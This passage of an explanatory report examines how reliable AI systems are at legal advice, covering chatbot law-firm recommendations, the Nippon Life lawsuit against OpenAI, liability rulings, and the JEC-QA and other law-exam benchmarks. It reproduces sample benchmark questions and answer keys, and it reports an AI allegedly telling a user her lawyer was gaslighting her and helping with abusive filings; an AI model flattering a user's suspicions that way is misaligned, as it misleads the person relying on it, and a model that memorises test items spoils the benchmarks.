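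People also ask chatbots which lawyer to hire. The charity Blind Justice UK asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the best solicitors in Doncaster for conveyancing, the legal work in property sales. *UK justice charity warns against taking AI's advice on law firms* (So, 2026) reports that all three put the same firm first, one that the solicitors' regulator had penalised. For Maidenhead, Claude suggested a firm that the regulator had closed down seven months earlier. When the charity asked whether a particular Norwich firm was a good choice, none of the chatbots mentioned that the firm had been fined for failing to replace client money.

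The chatbots had drawn on Google listings and review sites. They provided the disciplinary record when asked, but someone looking for a solicitor is unlikely to ask. The charity tried only a few questions, so its findings do not show how often this happens. But a house buyer who sends a deposit to a badly run firm could lose a lot of money, and the recommendation would give them no reason to suspect a problem.

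### Who has been held responsible?

In the cases above, courts penalized the people who filed the documents, not the companies that made the AI. Courts treat the signature on a document as a promise that someone has checked it. The appeals judges who suspended the lawyers in June 2026 said that it generally does not matter whether a machine or a person made the fabrication, because the breach happens when a lawyer signs and files it.

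*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the allegations in an Illinois lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life brought against OpenAI. In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that the settlement agreement ruled this out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her. According to Nippon, ChatGPT answered that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, including one with an invented citation.

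Nippon is suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts text and cannot have the knowledge or intent that such claims require. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tools, and that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model. The case was pending on 9 October 2026. Any money Nippon wins will go to the insurer itself, which had to respond to the filings, and not to the user who relied on the advice.

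Other rulings show how a company might become liable. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2026, according to Techdirt, a court in Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, because it regarded the summaries as Google's own content.

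The Air Canada case concerned information about the airline's own refunds, the DoNotPay case concerned the company's advertising, and the Google case concerned damaging statements about other companies. None of the three required a developer to pay someone who lost a legal claim because of a wrong answer. Someone who misses a deadline because of a general-purpose chatbot would have to persuade a court to go further than these cases did.

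### When AI help went well

Some people have won or settled disputes using the same tools. In October 2025, NBC News reported on a tenant in Long Beach, California, who was behind on her rent and had lost her eviction case. She used ChatGPT and Perplexity to prepare an appeal without a lawyer, and won. She avoided about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent, and said she could not have succeeded without AI. NBC also reported on a business owner in New Mexico who asked ChatGPT to criticise her arguments as a law professor would, and then negotiated a settlement over an unpaid debt.

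AI can also help people understand their own lawyers. One person in JUSTICE's UK survey pasted a lawyer's email into a chatbot and asked for it in "normal person language". This is less risky than asking a chatbot for a deadline or a precedent, because the lawyer can still correct a misunderstanding.

Winning does not prove that the AI was right, however. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations "because they were right on the merits" (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). In one of AFP's examples, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of the lawyer's request. Someone can also receive accurate advice and lose because the evidence is against them.

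### Why the record gives no error rate

Charlotin can count an invented citation only if someone puts it in a court document, the opponent or the judge notices it, the judge discusses it in a written decision, and Charlotin or his contacts can find that decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) points out that many invented citations are never mentioned in a decision, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts and do not appear on Westlaw.

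Even opposing lawyers may not tell the court about fabricated quotations. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025) describes an appeal in which a lawyer's briefs were full of them. The judges fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side its costs, partly because its lawyers had not alerted the court.

An error rate also requires the total number of answers or filings, including the correct ones, and nobody has that figure. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of documents filed by self-represented litigants. Most of those documents presumably contain no invented case.

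The database's 885 American entries for self-represented litigants could reflect very different error rates, depending on two unknown numbers: the share of documents with invented citations that the database includes, and the total number of documents these litigants filed with AI help. Suppose, hypothetically, that the database includes one in ten documents with an invented citation. The 885 entries would then represent 8,850 documents. If self-represented litigants had filed 100,000 documents with AI help, about 9% would have contained an invented citation. If they had filed a million, the figure would be about 0.9%. If the database included only one in a hundred, both percentages would be ten times higher.

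For the same reason, the database cannot show whether lawyers are more careful than other people, or which AI product is safest. Lee warns that his UK percentages are not a comparison of different groups' error rates. In Vaquill's count, ChatGPT was the most often named tool in the American lawyer entries, with about 57 mentions, but that may be because it has the most users. In 466 of the 587 entries, the tool was unidentified or only implied. Benchmarks can give an error rate because researchers check every answer, including the correct ones.

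## How was JEC-QA built, and how does it score an answer?

What an error rate on JEC-QA means depends on where the questions came from and on which answers count as correct.

Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2019) built *JEC-QA* around the National Judicial Examination, which people in China had to pass to become lawyers, judges or prosecutors. According to China Daily's *Introduction to national judicial examination* (2018), the Justice Ministry first held the exam in 2002, when more than 360,000 people took it and 7% qualified. In later years about 10% passed, and a reformed exam replaced it in 2018. JEC-QA was about 50 times the size of the largest earlier dataset of legal questions.

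### Mostly practice questions

The researchers collected 2,700 multiple-choice questions from the examinations of 2009 to 2017 and 30,371 practice exercises from websites for candidates. Removing duplicates cut the total from 33,071 to 26,365. They do not report how many of the 2,700 official questions remained, but these make up at most 10.2% of the dataset. An unknown number of the practice exercises may also be official questions from earlier years.

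A JEC-QA score therefore mainly measures performance on practice exercises, though later work does not always make this clear. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of language models for legal work and tests them on JEC-QA, says the dataset comes from the National Unified Legal Professional Qualification Examination. That reformed examination began the year after the last official questions in the dataset.

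Each question has four options, and about half the questions have more than one correct option. The questions average about 47 words, and the longest has 547. The researchers sorted them into knowledge-driven questions (KD-questions), which ask about the meaning or content of a legal concept or rule, and case-analysis questions (CA-questions), which give facts and ask for their legal consequence.

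| | One correct option | Several correct options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD-questions | 4,603 | 5,158 | 9,761 |
| CA-questions | 8,738 | 7,866 | 16,604 |
| All | 13,341 | 13,024 | 26,365 |

One KD-question asks which of four things count as property in civil law: a trademark, a star in the sky, gold teeth or fish in a pond. According to the answer key, only the fish do. In one CA-question, Alice owes Bob 3,000 yuan, and Bob accepts her offer to settle the debt with 10,000 yuan in counterfeit notes. Her crime, according to the key, is selling counterfeit money, not using it. The paper does not explain why, but presumably it matters that Bob knew the notes were fake and took them at a discount, so Alice was not passing them off as real.

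### Five kinds of reasoning

Zhong and colleagues also labelled questions by the kinds of reasoning they require. A question can require more than one kind, so the shares for each kind add up to more than 100%.

| Reasoning type | What the reader must do | KD-questions | CA-questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Find a passage that uses nearly the same words as the option | 65.9% | 23.9% | 40.5% |
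| Concept understanding | Recognise a legal concept in a description that does not name it | 36.4% | 42.8% | 40.2% |
| Numerical analysis | Do arithmetic with figures in the question | 4.6% | 14.9% | 10.8% |
| Multi-paragraph reading | Combine evidence from several passages | 19.7% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Draw a conclusion in several logical steps | 8.3% | 66.2% | 43.2% |

Word matching is the easiest type of reasoning. One question is which option is a form of state compensation, and according to a passage, monetary awards are one. Numerical analysis can be almost as simple. A company must call an extraordinary shareholders' meeting if its losses reach a third of its capital. A company with capital of 12 million yuan and losses of 5 million must therefore call one, because a third of its capital is 4 million.

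Multi-hop reasoning is harder because the reader must combine several passages. Zhong and colleagues give the example of two people who bring more than 1.5 million yuan in counterfeit currency into China. One passage gives a sentence of three years for transporting counterfeit money, and another gives seven years for smuggling it. A reader with only these two passages might choose both crimes. The reader also needs a third passage, on how a single act can amount to several crimes, and a fourth, under which the court should then convict for the most serious one. Smuggling carries the longer sentence, so it is the only correct answer.

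About two-thirds of CA-questions need this kind of reasoning, compared with one in twelve KD-questions. CA-questions are therefore closer to an adviser's task of applying a rule to facts, although the question still supplies those facts.

The dataset comes with a reference collection of 79,433 paragraphs, which the researchers say contains all the legal knowledge the examination requires. The collection combines 3,382 legal provisions with an official study guide of 215 chapters on 15 topics. The researchers typed the guide in by hand because they did not trust scanning software to read it accurately enough for searching.

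### Exact-match scoring and guessing

An answer to a JEC-QA question can be any combination of the four options except none, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible answers. In the main test, the models had to pick one without being told how many options were correct.

JEC-QA used exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when an answer includes every correct option and no wrong ones. If the correct options are A, B and D, an answer of A and B scores zero. Some benchmarks, such as *SATA-BENCH* (2025), also report a measure that gives partial credit. *SATA-BENCH*, which tests questions with several correct options, found that language models tend to choose too few options, which earns no credit under exact-match scoring.

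Someone who picks one of the 15 sets at random will be right about 6.7% of the time. If they know that exactly one option is correct, they will be right 25% of the time. The researchers ran a separate test on the 13,341 questions with one correct option, so a JEC-QA score means little unless the test is named. A score of 30% is barely better than chance on the single-answer questions but more than four times the chance rate on the full set.

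Someone who knows no law can beat 6.7% on the full set by always picking one option at random. About half the questions have a single correct option, and this strategy gets a quarter of those right, or about 12.7% of all questions.

Small errors compound under exact-match scoring, as they do across the steps of legal advice. If a model judged each of a question's four options with 73% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get only about 28% of the questions fully right (0.73 to the fourth power). A model with a low exact-match score may therefore have judged most of the options correctly.

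### Bob's sixteenth birthday

In one of the paper's examples, much depends on a single date. Bob was born on 27 February 1987. On 27 February 2003 he stole 5,000 yuan in cash, a laptop worth 13,000 yuan and some jewellery from Alice. Catherine saw him climbing back over the wall, and he stabbed her to death to escape. The options are robbery (A), theft (B), intentional homicide (C) and no crime (D).

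Logic alone rules out seven of the 15 sets. Bob cannot have committed both a crime and no crime, so D cannot be combined with any other option. That leaves eight sets: D alone and the seven combinations of A, B and C.

Bob took Alice's property, used violence to get away, and killed someone. Taken alone, these facts seem to support A, B and C together, but the question also comes with two passages about age. In the paper's translation of the first, a person who has reached 14 but is under 16 "will not constitute the crime of robbery and theft". (This one passage is not a reliable summary of Chinese law.) Under the second, a person counts as 14 from the day after their fourteenth birthday.

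By the same method, Bob legally turned 16 on 28 February 2003, the day after the theft. He was still 15 when he stole and killed, so the first passage rules out robbery and theft. That leaves either C alone or D alone. The exemption covers robbery and theft but not killing, so the answer is C, intentional homicide. Neither passage states that a 15-year-old can be guilty of homicide, so the reader must know this or infer it from what the exemption leaves out.

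If Bob had broken in a day later, the first passage would not have applied to him, and robbery and theft would again have been possible answers. A reader who missed the second passage would wrongly reach the same conclusion, because Bob appears to be 16 already.

Most of the models in the 2019 experiment chose all four options, including the contradictory D. When the researchers set D aside, the models still chose A, B and C. Both answers score zero, although the second is right to include C and leave out D. The researchers concluded that the models could connect each crime to the facts in one step but could not use the age rule to rule crimes out. They chose this single example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often the models failed in this way.

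### The 2019 experiment

The experiment predates ChatGPT by three years. Its models were much smaller programs that read passages and scored each option, or each set of options, rather than writing answers or holding conversations. The researchers trained them on 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, roughly 5,300.

The setup worked like a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system. First, a program guessed which two of 15 legal topics a question most likely concerned, and the right topic was one of the two 88.6% of the time. A search engine then retrieved 18 passages for each answer option, six from each topic and six from the legal provisions, for a total of up to 72 per question.

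The researchers checked the search results for a random sample of questions by hand. The search had found every relevant passage for 45.7% of the questions, only some for 35.8%, and none for 18.5%. It found every relevant passage for 59.6% of KD-questions, compared with 38.8% of CA-questions. A KD-question often names the concept it is about, which gives the search engine a word to look for, whereas the CA-question about Bob never mentions the rule for calculating age.

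The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in 2019. The first three columns use exact-match scoring over the 15 sets, and the last covers only questions with one correct option.

| | KD-questions | CA-questions | All questions | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with legal training | 77.46 | 84.72 | 81.12 | 84.06 |
| People without legal training | 71.11 | 58.00 | 64.21 | 70.00 |
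| Multi-Matching | 23.63 | 29.06 | 28.63 | 42.98 |
| Co-matching | 25.37 | 28.61 | 26.06 | 46.47 |
| SeaReader | 24.11 | 26.01 | 23.77 | 40.50 |
| DSQA | 18.41 | 23.25 | 22.69 | 42.63 |
| CBM | 22.54 | 22.50 | 22.53 | 38.69 |
| BERT | 21.13 | 23.72 | 22.51 | 39.56 |
| CSA | – | – | – | 21.03 |
| Random guessing | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 25.00 |

The best model on the full set, Multi-Matching, answered 28.63% of the questions correctly, more than four times the rate of random guessing and about twice the rate of picking a single option at random. CSA's answers never stabilized during training on the full set. On single-answer questions, CSA did worse than chance overall but scored 32% on the KD-questions and 35% on the CA-questions. An overall score cannot be lower than the scores on both question types, so the researchers probably trained a separate model for each column. Small differences between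 columns may therefore reflect differences in training.

Most models did better on CA-questions, even though these need multi-hop reasoning much more often. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because CA-questions involve simpler concepts, such as theft or murder. If they trained separate models, the CA models may also have done better because they had about 70% more questions to learn from.

The researchers blame the low scores on weak reasoning rather than poor searching. Co-matching answered only 31.7% of the questions correctly when the search had found every relevant passage, compared with 29.8% when it had found none. The right passages seem to have made little difference, although these groups of questions were small. Giving the model more passages helped only up to a point. On single-answer KD-questions, its accuracy rose from 30.1% with one passage from each source to 39.6% with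 six, but reached only 40.7% with 12 and did not rise further with 24.

The same team ran four models on JEC-QA the following year in *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), and none scored above 22.3% on all questions. The top score came from a version of BERT trained on Chinese legal documents, which did no better than the general version had in 2019. Co-matching's score fell from 26.06% to 21.2%. The 2020 paper lists 28,641 questions rather than 26,365 and doesn't explain the difference, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable. Current models score far higher than those tested in either year.

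### How well did people do?

Unlike examination candidates, the people in the experiment read the same retrieved passages as the models, which could total more than 4,000 words for one question. Those with legal training worked in legal professions, and the others had no legal experience.

People without legal training answered 64.21% of the questions correctly, more than twice the best model's score. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the models' weaker reasoning, because the human participants had the same passages and no special knowledge of law. That is probably right, but the passages cannot fully explain the human scores. The search had found everything relevant for only about 46% of the questions, so people must sometimes have relied on partial evidence, common sense or a process of elimination, such as recognizing that Bob cannot have committed both murder and no crime.

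Legal training made more difference on CA-questions, where trained people scored 84.72% and untrained people 58.00%, than on KD-questions, where they scored 77.46% and 71.11%. The researchers attribute the larger gap to the search, which often missed passages that CA-questions required. A trained person who already knows the rule can answer without the passage.

These human scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how many answers they scored, but the percentages offer a clue. A score of 64.21% fits 61 correct answers out of 95, and 81.12% fits 116 out of 143. The scores for the two kinds of question fit these totals as well:

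| | KD-questions | CA-questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without legal training | 32 of 45 | 29 of 50 | 61 of 95 |
| With legal training | 55 of 71 | 61 of 72 | 116 of 143 |

The paper doesn't report these counts, which are inferred from the percentages. Multiples of them would give the same percentages, so the real numbers could be larger, such as 190 and 286.

If the smaller counts are right, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

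1.96 × √(0.6421 × 0.3579 / 95) ≈ 0.096

for people without legal training, or 9.6 percentage points either way. Their true score could plausibly lie anywhere between about 55% and 74%. For people with legal training the margin is 6.4 points, giving a range from about 75% to 88%. Doubling the number of answers would reduce the margins to about 6.8 and 4.5 points. The best model's margin is only about 1.2 points, because it answered thousands of questions.

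The formula also treats every answer as independent. If only a few people supplied the answers, one unusually able or careless person could shift a group's score, and the real margins would be wider.

Even so, the 36-point gap between untrained people and the best model of 2019 is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The 17-point gap between trained and untrained people is less certain, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from the CA-questions, where the gap is 27 points with a margin of 16. On KD-questions the gap is 6 points, also with a margin of 16, so the experiment does not show that legal training helped with them.

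## How well do language models do on law examinations?

The best model in the 2019 experiment answered 28.63% of JEC-QA questions correctly. In a test published in February 2026, the best of 15 newer models scored 65.34%. Some examinations elsewhere are now very easy for the strongest models. In results from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored within four points of full marks on the multiple-choice part of that year's Japanese bar examination. Models do less well on written papers.

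### JEC-QA scores since 2019

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, did no better on JEC-QA than the much smaller programs of 2019. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a collection of tests drawn from human examinations, tested it on 1,000 KD-questions and 1,000 CA-questions. ChatGPT answered about one in five correctly. Random guessing would score higher if every question had a single correct option, so the sample presumably included questions with several.

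*LegalOne* reports the February 2026 scores. The table below gives eight of the 15 models from *LegalOne* after the AGIEval results, all as percentages.

| Model | Published | KD-questions | CA-questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 33.4 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4, shown five solved examples | 2023 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | February 2026 | 46.27 | 38.18 | 42.23 |
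| Qwen3-8B | February 2026 | 48.44 | 40.78 | 44.61 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | February 2026 | 54.58 | 45.72 | 50.15 |
| GPT-5 | February 2026 | 60.88 | 57.83 | 59.35 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | February 2026 | 65.16 | 58.98 | 62.07 |
| LegalOne-8B | February 2026 | 63.19 | 61.52 | 62.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | February 2026 | 67.88 | 61.04 | 64.46 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | February 2026 | 69.49 | 61.19 | 65.34 |

The averages give both question types equal weight, although CA-questions make up 63% of the dataset. Weighting each type by its number of questions would lower the leading model's score by about a point.

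Newer or larger models do not always score higher. DeepSeek-R1 beat the later DeepSeek-v3.2 by 14 points, probably because R1 was built to write out long reasoning before it answers. LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on Chinese legal texts, beat GPT-5. It also scored 18 points higher than Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of about the same size. LegalOne-8B's own developers ran these tests, but its lead over Qwen3-8B suggests that a model can learn much of what JEC-QA requires by studying Chinese law.

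None of the 15 models is among the strongest of late 2026. *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones in October, including GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, but it used two other Chinese benchmarks, LexEval and LawBench, and does not report a separate JEC-QA score.

All 15 models in the February test did better on KD-questions than on CA-questions, whereas most of the 2019 models did worse on KD-questions. This is probably because the 2019 models had to find each rule in retrieved passages, while current models are trained on text that repeats the common definitions and rules many times, so recalling a rule is now easier for them than applying it to facts.

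### Have models overtaken people on JEC-QA?

Kimi-K2-thinking's score of 65.34% cannot safely be compared with the 2019 human scores, which were 64.21% for people without legal training and 81.12% for people with it. The people could read passages retrieved for each question, while the models in the February test had no search step. The samples differ too. The 2019 models answered questions held back from training, whereas AGIEval took its questions from the start of the training set because the official test set is not public. The human scores also probably rest on few answers.

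Changing the prompt can move a score by several points. Adding five solved examples raised GPT-4's score on KD-questions from 33.4% to 41.3%, while asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to 31.9%. Scores for the same model can differ much more between research teams. *LegalOne* gives Qwen3-8B 60.06% on LexEval, while Pang and colleagues give it 18.04%, or 28.47% with an AI judge. Part of the gap comes from how each team graded written answers, so comparing figures from different papers could mislead a reader.

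AGIEval also relabelled the human scores from the 2019 experiment. It presents the results for people without legal training as the average of all examination candidates, and the results for people with legal training as the top 10%. The participants were not examination candidates, and nobody had ranked them.

The best model scores 8 points below the legally trained people on KD-questions and 23 points below them on CA-questions. This difference may be more informative than the size of the overall gap. The passages cannot easily explain it, because the 2019 search found everything relevant less often for CA-questions. With so few human answers, the difference is only suggestive, but it fits other signs that models are worse at applying rules than at recalling them.

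### How the question format changes the score

GPT-4o scored 42% on JEC-QA but 66% on a set of Taiwanese examination questions, and GPT-5 scored 59% and 77%. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) collected the 16,493 Taiwanese questions from professional and civil service examinations held between 2020 and 2024. The best of the 13 models it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 81.0%. Taiwanese and Chinese law differ, and so do the question formats. Every Taiwanese question in the set has one correct option, while half of JEC-QA's questions have several, and a model must choose all of them and no others to be marked correct.

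In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 law examinations at the University of Zurich. To isolate the effect of format, they changed only the number of options in 385 of the multiple-choice questions. Each question had five statements, and each option was a different combination of them, such as "only the first and third are correct".

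| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |

Lucky guesses become rarer as options are added, but that explains only part of the fall. Suppose Gemini knew the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guessed the rest. Its score with four options would then mean that

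*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.686, so *k* ≈ 0.58.

If the model knew 58% of the answers and guessed the rest, it should have scored about 59% with 32 options (0.58 + 0.42/32), but it scored 36%. Guessing therefore explains only part of the drop from its four-option score, and elimination probably explains the rest. With four options, judging one or two of the five statements may be enough to rule out the other three answers. The 32 options cover every possible combination of the five statements (2⁵), so the model must judge all five correctly. A client's question comes with no options to eliminate, so the four-option score is the least relevant to legal advice.

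On a larger set of questions with 16 options each, GPT-5.2 (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (52.4%) scored highest in results added in 2026. Random guessing would score about 6%.

*JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the format by splitting questions from the Japanese bar examinations of 2015 to 2024 into 3,464 true-or-false statements. It reports an F1 score, which combines the share of statements a model called true that were true with the share of true statements it recognised. A perfect score is 1, and random answers would score about 0.49. The best of 26 model set-ups, Claude Opus 4.1 with its reasoning mode on and four solved examples, scored 0.861.

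Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.055 without examples, far below random guessing. The researchers had asked for only a 1 or 0, but it usually added an explanation after the digit, and they counted any such reply as "false". With four examples to copy, it scored 0.751, so the first score is almost useless as a measure of how much Japanese law it knew.

Every model gave the wrong answer on one statement, about a man who lives alone and burns down his own insured house to claim the money, endangering the public. Under Japanese law he is guilty of burning an uninhabited building that belongs to someone else, even though in ordinary language the house is inhabited and belongs to him. Courts treat a building as uninhabited if nobody but the offender lives there, and the criminal code treats insured property as another person's.

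### Better than which candidates?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated US bar examination. The claim became the best-known result in the field. The examination includes multiple-choice questions, essays and practical writing tasks.

Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) examined the claim that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam. That figure appeared to be based on the February sitting in Illinois, which attracts many people who failed in July and who tend to score lower. Compared with candidates in a July sitting, GPT-4's score was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

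Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score, so the main dispute was over which test-takers GPT-4 should be compared with. He also questioned the essay marks, because the grading had not followed the official procedure. For someone choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer, the relevant comparison is with people who passed, since the others cannot practise. Compared with them, GPT-4 was about average overall and weak at writing. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times.

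### Official pass marks in Japan and Taiwan

The Japanese results are the most recent, and they are the easiest to interpret because they use the official marking rules. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) tested models on the multiple-choice papers, which carry 175 points.

| | 2024 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 93 | 99 |
| Average of all candidates | – | 118.1 |
| Average of successful candidates | – | 126.2 |
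| XLaw-JP-27B | 129 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 173 | 171 |

Opus 5.5 may have been given retrieved statutes, as XLaw-JP-27B was. Contamination, where exam questions appear in a model's training data, could have helped with the 2024 exam, which had been public for two years. It is less likely for the 2026 exam, which came out only in the middle of that year.

XLaw-JP-27B is Shin's own model, small enough to run on a single graphics card in a law firm's office. It passed all three papers it took, from 2024 to 2026, by answering each question four times and choosing the most common answer. Single attempts were less dependable, with totals that could vary by 10 to 16 points between runs. Candidates also need 40% in every subject, and on the 2025 paper two of the model's four runs failed constitutional law despite totals well above the pass mark.

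A model can do well on single statements and still fail the full examination. Qwen3-Swallow 32B, a Japanese model that reasons at length, beat XLaw-JP-27B on a sample of the true-or-false statements from JBE-QA, but it scored 82 on the full 2026 examination and failed. Its long reasoning often used up the space allowed for an answer, and it gave no readable answer to 12% of examination questions.

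In Taiwan, the standard for passing a law examination depends heavily on the examination's purpose. Aspiring lawyers answer the same essay questions as aspiring judges and prosecutors, although the two examinations weight the subjects differently. To pass, lawyers must finish in the top third and score above a fixed minimum of about 350 of the 900 points for the legal subjects. Only enough judges and prosecutors pass to fill the available posts, roughly the top 5% to 10% of those who reach the essay stage.

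Chen and colleagues compared 13 models' essays with Taiwan's pass marks for lawyers and judges. Five models reached the mark for lawyers, but none reached the mark for judges, which is higher partly because Taiwan needs fewer judges than lawyers. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest score, was more than 100 points behind the top 3% of candidates. These comparisons are approximate because AI graded the models' essays, while human examiners graded the candidates'.

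### Written papers

GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B scored within three points of each other on the multiple-choice questions but differed more on the Taiwanese essays. The AI judges found that Qwen3-235B fully covered 115 of the 580 points in the official marking guides, while GPT-4o fully covered 52.

GPT-5 fully covered 166 points, the most of any model, but left out 185, nearly a third of the total. Its score still came close to the average for successful candidates.

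Fan and colleagues also tested models on 2,541 written questions from the Zurich examinations. Three AI judges graded each answer against a professor's reference answer, and the lowest grade counted. GPT-5 scored highest, with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 62.9. Models did worse on questions about Swiss law than on international or general ones.

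*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Indian law examinations, with human examiners marking the written answers. The first test used 6,218 multiple-choice questions from law school admission tests and examinations for judges in Delhi, with the official deduction for wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the top candidates' average on all four of these examinations. On the admission test for postgraduate law, it averaged 102.8 out of 120, compared with 88.6 for the top candidates. The comparison for the Delhi judges' examinations is less certain, because the paper gives averages for the top candidates but also says that their marks were never released.

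The written test was the 2023 examination for advocates-on-record, the only lawyers who may file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five of these advocates marked Gemini's answers and those of that year's top candidate without knowing which were which. The averages below come from their individual marks.

| Paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and procedure | 68.4 | 81.6 |
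| Advocacy and professional ethics | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Leading cases | 62.4 | 74.4 |

Gemini matched the top candidate on ethics. The paper also describes the result on leading cases as a statistical tie, but four of the five advocates gave Gemini at least 12 marks less, and the fifth gave equal marks. The advocates complained that Gemini's answers missed precedents, cited well-known cases without showing why they mattered, and contained padding. They often suspected from the style that AI had written the answers, which may have affected the marks they gave.

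The results were worst on the fourth paper, which tested drafting. An examiner called one document that Gemini had drafted "not evaluable". The parties were missing or in the wrong form, the court's rules were cited by the wrong numbers, and one statement about the court fee was wrong. The researchers then left drafting out of the comparison. A single attempt, made without the court's templates, shows little about how often a model would fail, but a court could refuse a filing with these defects even if its argument were good.

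Across these countries, models do best when the question includes the answer and they only have to recognise it. They do less well when they must decide which points matter, and worst on the procedure and forms of a particular court. Part of this difference is due to the age of the models, since the written tests used models from 2025 or earlier, while the near-perfect Japanese score came from a late-2026 model. Current models would probably do better on the written tests.

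### What a pass mark means for a machine

A candidate can pass a law examination despite making many errors. In Japan in 2026, a candidate could lose 43% of the multiple-choice points and still pass that stage. This is tolerable for people because the examination is only one of several safeguards. The Indian advocates' examination, for example, is open only to lawyers with four years of practice and a year of training under someone who already holds the qualification. A chatbot can pass the same paper without either, and its user may have nobody to check the answer.

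Examiners also assume that a sample of questions represents the rest of the subject. A person who can solve hard problems in contract law can usually solve the easier ones, or knows when to look something up. Models' abilities are less even. XLaw-JP-27B passed three bar papers, but in the examination for patent attorneys it correctly answered only 12 of 40 questions on patents and similar rights, where guessing would get eight. Shin notes that these questions depend on procedural details such as deadlines. Even Opus 5.5, with its 171 points, covered only 47.5% of a checklist when it reviewed contracts, although it scored 97.8% on a small drafting task.

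Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the essay paper of the Taiwanese lawyers' examination. Chen and colleagues also gave it the facts of real criminal cases and asked which provisions applied. Only 5.7% of the provisions it cited matched those in the judgments, and 24.1% did not exist. The test was strict, since it compared references down to the paragraph and subparagraph, but a more lenient test would still count the invented provisions as errors.

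Human candidates also make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion often catches an error, but different models may make the same mistakes. In one Taiwanese question, a widower gives one of his two sons 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other the same amount to open a shop. He then dies, leaving 3 million. The task is to work out how much the son who studied abroad inherits.

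Taiwan's Civil Code treats the money for the shop, but not the money for studying, as an advance on the inheritance. The calculation therefore starts from 4.5 million, and each son's share is 2.25 million. The shopkeeper has already had 1.5 million of his, so he receives 0.75 million and the student receives 2.25 million. All 13 models got this wrong, and 11 of them chose the obvious answer of half, or 1.5 million. If the student had checked one chatbot's answer by asking another, the second would very probably have confirmed the mistake, which would have cost him 750,000 dollars.

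## What does a JEC-QA score show about reliability?

A high JEC-QA score is good evidence that a model can recall rules from many areas of Chinese law and can often work out which of four stated conclusions follow from facts that someone else has set out. Exact-match scoring makes it hard to score well by luck. If errors are independent, a model must judge roughly 90% of the individual options correctly to reach about 65%, the best score in February 2026.

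The dataset is also large enough to distinguish models whose scores are close. On all 26,365 questions, the 95% margin of error for a score of 65% is about 0.6 points either way, and on a sample of 2,000 it is about 2.1 points. A Japanese bar paper has only 77 questions, so its margin is much wider. These margins account for chance in which questions a test includes, but not for wrong answer keys or questions that were in a model's training data.

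### Answer keys from before the Civil Code

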